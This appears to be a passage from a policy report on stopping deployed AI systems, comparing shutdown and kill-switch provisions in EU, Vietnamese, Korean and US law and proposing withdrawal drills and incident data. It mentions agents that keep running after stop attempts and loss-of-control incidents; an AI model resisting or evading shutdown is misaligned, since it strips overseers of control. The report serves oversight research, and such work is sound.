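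When stopping an AI system takes several companies, someone has to coordinate them. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later said that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. Perez found no law that requires the companies behind an agent to help one another stop it.

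Halting one part of a system can make the rest more dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following the railway's instructions, left its locomotive shut down. The locomotive had been keeping the air brakes pressurized. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where explosions killed 47 people. A company's plan for stopping an agent should therefore specify the order of the steps, what must keep running, and whom to call at each supplier.

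The obvious way to test such a plan is a withdrawal drill, in which the organizers halt the agent in one place at a time and check an hour later for anything still active. Limiting how many tools the agent can use would make this easier, because each tool adds a connection that someone has to close.

### What the law requires

Perez also reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. This count slightly understates how common such requirements are in law, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on one narrow subject, companion chatbots. Still, only three of the seven deal with an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older Korean law on information technology.

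The other four are China's rules on generative AI and on humanlike chatbots, Korea's newer AI law, and a California law on labeling AI content. They mostly concern a service or a customer's use of it. The California law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the required labels.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must the means to stop exist? | Can officials order a running system to stop? |
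|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Yes, for high-risk systems | Only through a recall |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Not explicitly | Yes, after a serious incident |
| Korea's information technology law | In force | No, only recommended | Yes, to prevent imminent harm to people |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Yes | Yes, after certain incidents |
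| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No | No |

The European and Korean laws have opposite gaps. The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt, but no public official has the authority to press it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official could make a valid request that nobody is able to carry out.

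The EU law also requires an organization using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk even when used as instructed. This resembles a tripwire, but the organization itself decides whether the condition is met, often with little information beyond what the maker supplied. Nobody has to confirm afterward that the system has stopped.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products. The deal still needed formal adoption when Shelby described it in July. The EU's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began sooner, in August. It can inspect the models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to a news report republished as Office of Rep.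 Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Vietnam's law divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible state agency can order a suspension whether or not they have acted. The agency must wait for an incident unless the system was already running when the law took effect.

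### American bills and the White House accord

No American law specifically on AI lets officials stop a running system. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have the means to carry out a "full shutdown". They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that most stopping rules ignore. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

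The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, would provide both the means and the authority to stop AI. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The department could issue such an order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

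The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that if the company offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The training and revenue thresholds keep the burden off small companies, but they leave out many systems that a hospital or a state might depend on.

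The bill's sponsors say it addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and June's order against Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). As written, it would probably have applied to neither. The Hugging Face attack began during structured testing, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that was not yet on sale. Officials feared what people might do with Fable 5, but no harm on the scale the bill requires had occurred. A power meant to prevent disasters should cover serious, imminent threats as well as incidents that have already happened.

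Supporters of a kill switch also disagree about who should control it. Republican senator John Kennedy wants the companies to have that power rather than any government, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers a switch insufficient and wants continuous automated monitoring. The study's many unused stops lend his view some support, since a switch achieves nothing until someone notices a reason to use it. They are also evidence against leaving the decision entirely to companies.

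In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, and Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If it doesn't pass by then, Lieu would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where his party controls both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the new majority to act on AI but say the form is still unclear. Two other bills, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, are also in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

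The White House accord that six large technology companies signed on September 29 recommends internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee. On December 3, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither the accord nor the new deadlines cover halting a system. The auditors might find the evidence needed to trigger a tripwire, but if they found a dangerous system already in use, the accord would not oblige anyone to stop it.

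### Matching the safeguard to the system

The evidence favors sunset clauses for software that scores or ranks people, such as COMPAS. The means to stop such software already exist, and people can usually do the work without it, so a lapse would be tolerable. Critics of COMPAS had to persuade a court to intervene, whereas a sunset clause would have required the software's supporters to persuade someone to renew it.

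Tripwires look most useful for systems that advise people and for autonomous systems that people can already stop, because the usual failure in both groups was that nobody acted. Vehicles and robots need automatic stops, because a person would often react too late. A city can also limit where they operate until their sensors are good enough.

For software agents, withdrawal drills and limits on integration seem the better use of effort. The support for this is weaker than the evidence on vehicles, because it comes mainly from the argument about the six halting places and from the Hugging Face attack.

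The case for manual fallback in essential services, such as hospitals, still rests on the cyberattacks described earlier and not on the incident study.

### Data that could settle the question

A better study would record when someone first noticed the problem, who could have halted the system, whether that person was allowed to, and whether anyone asked them to. It would also record how long the stop took, what kept running afterward, and whether people could take over the system's work. Most importantly, it would include successful stops, which are mostly missing from the present database.

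A study of this question would need to cover many more software agents. Estimating how often the technology to stop an agent is missing, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, would take about 100 incidents in which an agent kept running. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require reports of serious incidents, but none provides for publishing the individual reports. Researchers could learn much more if regulators released the reports without company names or sensitive details.

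Comparing Vietnam with the EU might offer a rough test. In 2026, Vietnam gave officials the authority to suspend AI systems, while the EU may not require systems to have a built-in means of stopping them until December 2027. If incidents in which no one stopped the system became rarer in Vietnam but not in the EU before then, that would suggest that a lack of authority had been the main obstacle, although the two differ in many other ways.

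Withdrawal drills could distinguish between the two explanations more directly. If a manager orders a stop and staff can't carry it out, the organization lacks the means. But staff may stop the system within minutes in every drill, while managers leave it running after serious errors on ordinary days. In that case, more drills won't help, and the organization needs a rule that takes the decision away from those managers.
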